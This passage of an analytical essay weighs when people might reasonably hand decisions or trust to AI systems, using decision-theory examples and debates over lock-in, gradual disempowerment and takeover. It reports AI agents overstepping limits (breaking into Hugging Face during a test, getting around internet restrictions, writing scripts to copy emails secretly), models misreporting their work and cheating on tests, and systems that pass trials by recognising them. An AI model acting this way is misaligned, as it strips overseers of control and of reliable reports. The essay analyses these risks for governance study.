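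Letting the agent make every decision requires much more, even if it shares her aims. She must have what philosophers call total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity *X* to be at least *t*, she must expect at least *t* as well:

E[*X* | the agent's expectation of *X* ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*,

where E is her own expectation. If the town's system expected at least £90 million of flood damage, a council with total trust would expect at least £90 million too, and would defer in the same way about everything else.

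If the agent's aims may differ from those of the person delegating, she also needs near-perfect alignment. For any two acts she might consider, the agent must prefer the one she would prefer if she knew its beliefs and aims. Otherwise there would be some decision on which she would regret delegating.

She can accept more disagreement if she delegates only one kind of decision. Suppose she will be offered a bet on rain, and she thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. A forecaster always says either 60 or 40 per cent. She believes it is far too cautious, because she thinks it always rains when the forecaster says 60 and never when it says 40. If the bet would win her 10p if it rains and lose her 90p if it doesn't, she would take it on hearing "60 per cent", but the forecaster would refuse it. She should still let the forecaster decide, because at any stakes she would do at least as well as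 if she bet without hearing the forecast.

Access to more options can make up for a decider's imperfect alignment. Suppose Alice can open three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and Bob can open those and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Both leave the bad box shut and get 0 from it, so Alice averages about 0.67 a box and Bob 1.9. She would gain by delegating to him even if he kept 1 from each box. But some of the added options can be terrible. A flood system that could negotiate with towns upstream might find a better scheme than any on the council's list, but one that controlled the sluice gates could flood the streets.

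The theory assumes agents with consistent beliefs and preferences, which current AI systems may not have. Herrmann and colleagues think the theory is still informative, because if total delegation is this hard with a consistent agent, it will be harder with one whose aims are unclear.

### How much doubt is too much

The two-state bet can be extended to show why the stakes matter. As an illustration, suppose there is a probability *q* that the agent wants the opposite outcome, in which case it causes a loss of *L*. Delegating is then worth

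(1 − *q*) × 1 − *q* × *L*,

which is better than the 0 from choosing alone only if *q* is below 1/(1 + *L*). If the loss is 1, the person should delegate as long as the chance of bad aims is below 50 per cent. If the loss is 99, the chance must be below 1 per cent, although the agent's forecasts are just as good. A town can therefore reasonably use grant software that it has serious doubts about, and refuse to give a far better system control of the sluice gates.

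The limit rises if keeping control is dangerous too. If choosing alone would bring an expected loss of *D* instead of 0, she should delegate when *q* is below (1 + *D*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* at 99 and *D* at 9, the limit is 10 per cent. Much of the dispute about handing over control is over the sizes of *q*, *L* and *D*, and nobody can reliably measure any of them for a future AI system.

### AI systems that exceeded their authority

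Recent incidents give some evidence about *q*. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up when a task gets hard.

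In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI said this was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In August, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation had also found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

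None of this shows that AI systems want to rule anyone. The agent that broke into Hugging Face to pass a test may have had no further aim, but its motive made little difference to the company. A system that ignores its limits because it is too eager to complete a task counts towards *q* as much as one with a secret plan. Developers also can't always explain what they find. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected this was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't certain.

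Models differ widely in how often they break the rules to get a better score without doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in tests by the security company Gray Swan, the rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two of Anthropic's Claude models and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range suggests that cheating depends on how developers train a model and is not an unavoidable result of capability. But even at 0.8 per cent, a system that made 1,000 similar decisions would cheat on about eight of them. The test also covered only 25 scenarios, and it can't reveal an aim that a system would act on only after gaining power.

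OpenAI's tests did stop the release, and in September the company also paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. People could still intervene in both cases. But many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, so cancelling a launch doesn't remove the danger. Outsiders also get much of their information from the companies themselves. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitting that the company had disclosed incidents more slowly than it would have liked.

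### Hidden aims, power grabs and lock-in

Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AI to eventually make most high-stakes decisions, thinks the danger of a misaligned AI affects when to hand over control. He says that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, and he expects them to be able to check fairly soon after advanced AI arrives. But survival is a poor test for people who have to decide beforehand. His better answer is that they can hand over control gradually as their evidence improves.

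He also accepts that companies or governments might build AI systems to serve their own interests and put them in charge. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, warns that unconstrained control of powerful enough AI could let one person or a small group take over. Bentham's Bulldog would regulate the most influential AI systems as strictly as nuclear weapons, perhaps through a joint international project. Alternatively, governments could require leading AI models from several companies to agree on a plan before adopting it, while people and other AI systems checked the models for collusion.

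Requiring models from different companies to agree would help if one company had secretly made its model loyal to itself. It would help less against a flaw that all the models shared, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Both proposals also need governments to cooperate and enforce strict rules on powerful companies, and a world that could do this well would have less need of an AI ruler.

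Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry about lock-in, the danger that a bad arrangement becomes permanent, by arguing that people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He doesn't see why it is safer to start with people in control and possibly hand power to AI later than to start with AI in control and possibly hand it back. If AI is given control early, he would include a legal way for people to retake it, similar to a constitutional convention.

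Keeping control is easier to reverse than handing it over. A government that keeps control this year can hand it over next year, but one that has handed it over can recover it only if the AI cooperates or people can force it to. After a decision handoff alone, people could still force the AI to return control, and a legal route back would be valuable. After a trust handoff, the law would protect them only as long as the AI chose to obey it.

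### Gradual disempowerment

People might also lose control without any AI or dictator seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Voters and shoppers can influence them through their choices. Less visibly, companies also depend on workers and customers, and governments on taxpayers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output.

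AI could weaken that influence by doing the work people now do. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A strike by half the workforce would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue. If taxes on AI companies' profits provided nearly all the revenue and taxes on wages only 5 per cent, the same strike would cost it 2.5 per cent. People might still have the vote, but the government would have less reason to fear them or look after them.

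Competition would push companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that had people check every decision could lose business to one that did not. Companies that relied on AI could then spend their profits lobbying against rules that protected human jobs. People might stay rich while losing influence over decisions, which Kulveit and his colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not meet their basic needs. Making each AI system obey its designers would not prevent this, because every designer would face the same competition.

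*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that each delegation might be reasonable even if together they weaken people's means of challenging decisions. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore their influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how that could happen. Institutions that see human deliberation as slow and expensive delegate more, people lose the ability to make the decisions themselves, and eventually they can't mount a serious challenge.

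Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the problem but leave out resistance. People who see their jobs and influence disappearing may organise against AI, and countries may adopt it at different speeds or reverse course. The expectation of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. These are good reasons not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but they don't show that the resistance would win. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right about leverage, a strike or boycott would work best early, before most people had noticed a problem.

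Relying on AI doesn't always mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in people's real use of chatbots, does not count deference as harmful in itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A resident who follows an evacuation warning without checking it loses no power if the town can still replace a bad forecaster.

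Bentham's Bulldog says one good way of handing control to AI would partly resemble gradual disempowerment, but with morally scrupulous AI systems instead of profit-maximising ones. He expects people to lose control of most important decisions in the long run anyway, because competition favours the more capable decider. But competition might also favour AI systems with fewer scruples, so his version depends on people imposing rules while they still can.

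### Acting too early or too late

Leaders might hand over control despite serious doubts because the alternatives look worse. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo gives the example of an arms race on the brink of world war, where letting AI handle strategy and diplomacy might be the best remaining option. Rivals such as the United States and China might also use AI systems to enforce agreements they would not trust each other to keep.

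One reader of the post added that people can't be trusted to hold weapons of mass destruction for centuries. If human control carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, the risk over 300 years is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45 per cent. That is a reason to change something eventually, but not to hurry. If handing over control today had a 10 per cent chance of an equally bad catastrophe, and ten years of research would cut that to 1 per cent, waiting would add about 2 percentage points of risk from human control and remove 9 from the handover. If the annual risk were 2 per cent, waiting would add about 18 points, and handing over control today would be safer.

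The argument from speed also assumes that people can't slow events down. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems aligned with human values might slow progress soon after taking over, because the pace would alarm them. They might negotiate better than people, and rivals who could inspect their code might trust them more. One reader doubted that inspecting the code would help, since developers train current systems instead of writing them line by line, and can't simply read off their intentions. But if AI can help rivals agree to slow down, it might do so as a mediator, before anyone gives it control. OpenAI and Anthropic have already called on the industry to slow down, though reaching an agreement would be much harder.

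Kokotajlo expects powerful people to hand off trust to AI systems too early, while the risks outweigh the benefits, but to hand off decisions too late, long after human involvement has become mostly an obstacle. AI systems could then be able to take over the world while problems they could have solved remain unsolved. He isn't confident about this, because it can make sense for people to keep making the decisions even when they trust an AI to obey.

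If he is right, requiring a person to approve every decision would make people feel safer than they are, because it would limit what AI decides but not what it could do. The dangerous step may also be hard to notice. Another reader doubted that anyone will ever make a choice that feels like handing over trust. Bentham's Bulldog expects even a gradual handoff to include clear decisions, such as a vote to give AI control of the legal system. By then, AI might already run the computers, factories and weapons that people would need to enforce a refusal.

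### Whether AI would hand control back

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives several reasons why AI systems might return control voluntarily. They might decide that the handoff was a mistake, or finish a limited task such as dealing with a dangerous rival AI. They might find that they can't go further without becoming more capable than is safe. They might also realise that their own aims were wrong and admit it. The post recommends that they pursue minimal goals by cautious methods, and postpone choices such as how to settle space until they understand people's values better.

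These are mostly reasons for well-meaning systems to hand back control. A system with bad aims would do so only if it were still honest about whether it should keep control. People are therefore least able to rely on a system to hand back control when its aims are bad, which is when they most need it to.

They would also need to be able to govern again. A reader of the post argued that reviewing an AI system's proposals doesn't preserve the skill of producing them. People learn to judge difficult work by doing it, and organisations tend to delegate the expensive decisions first, which are the ones people learn the most from. An official might write competent-sounding reviews for years after losing the ability to draw up a plan herself. Keeping people in practice would also seem more wasteful as the AI performed better.

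### Who chooses the AI

People would also have to choose the AI, its aims and when to hand over control. If they make bad collective decisions, they may get any of these wrong. The worse their judgement is, the more they would gain from a good AI ruler, but the less likely they are to pick one. This problem doesn't automatically favour keeping control, since keeping it is also a collective decision and may be a mistake.

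Choosing a decider can be much easier than making the decisions. A patient who can't operate on herself can still compare surgeons' records. If a council tests two forecasting systems on 50 past questions, the councillors only have to count each system's correct answers. If one system tends to be right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, the better one will get the higher score about 98 per cent of the time.

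How much this helps depends on why people decide badly. If they lack knowledge, a good test can make up for some of it. If officials have bad incentives, as they did in Robodebt, the same incentives will affect which system they buy and what they tell it to do. If people want different things, they will disagree about the AI's aims, and no test score can show whether it should protect homes before warehouses. Bentham's Bulldog would ask the AI whether moral truths exist, once people had some assurance that it was good at philosophy, but people would have to judge that assurance first.

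The problem is therefore most serious for a single, permanent transfer of power over questions whose answers nobody can check. The outcome would depend on one choice by people whose judgement is supposedly unreliable, and they could not correct it later. A defender of the transfer could still argue that delay would be even more dangerous, but the same people would have to judge that claim.

Gradual, reversible trials largely avoid the problem, because people don't have to choose well the first time. The town could let software award grants for two years, compare its record with the staff's, and keep whichever did better. Herrmann and his colleagues describe repeated delegation as a process of learning which decider gets better results. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

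A trial also has to be able to expose bad aims. Suppose the council thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has them, and that a well-aligned system would always pass the trial. If a system with bad aims would fail 99 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the chance of bad aims to

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. If it would fail only 10 per cent of the time, because it recognised the test or was waiting for more power, a pass still leaves a chance of about 9 per cent. The first result would be good enough when a bad system could cause a loss of 99 in the earlier illustration, and the second would be far too weak.

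Finally, a series of reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one. Suppose the town hands over ten services one at a time, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of leaving the town with the staff and records it would need to take that service back. The chance that it could take back all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Before each new handover, the council could have its staff run an earlier service without the AI for a month, and postpone the handover if they couldn't manage.
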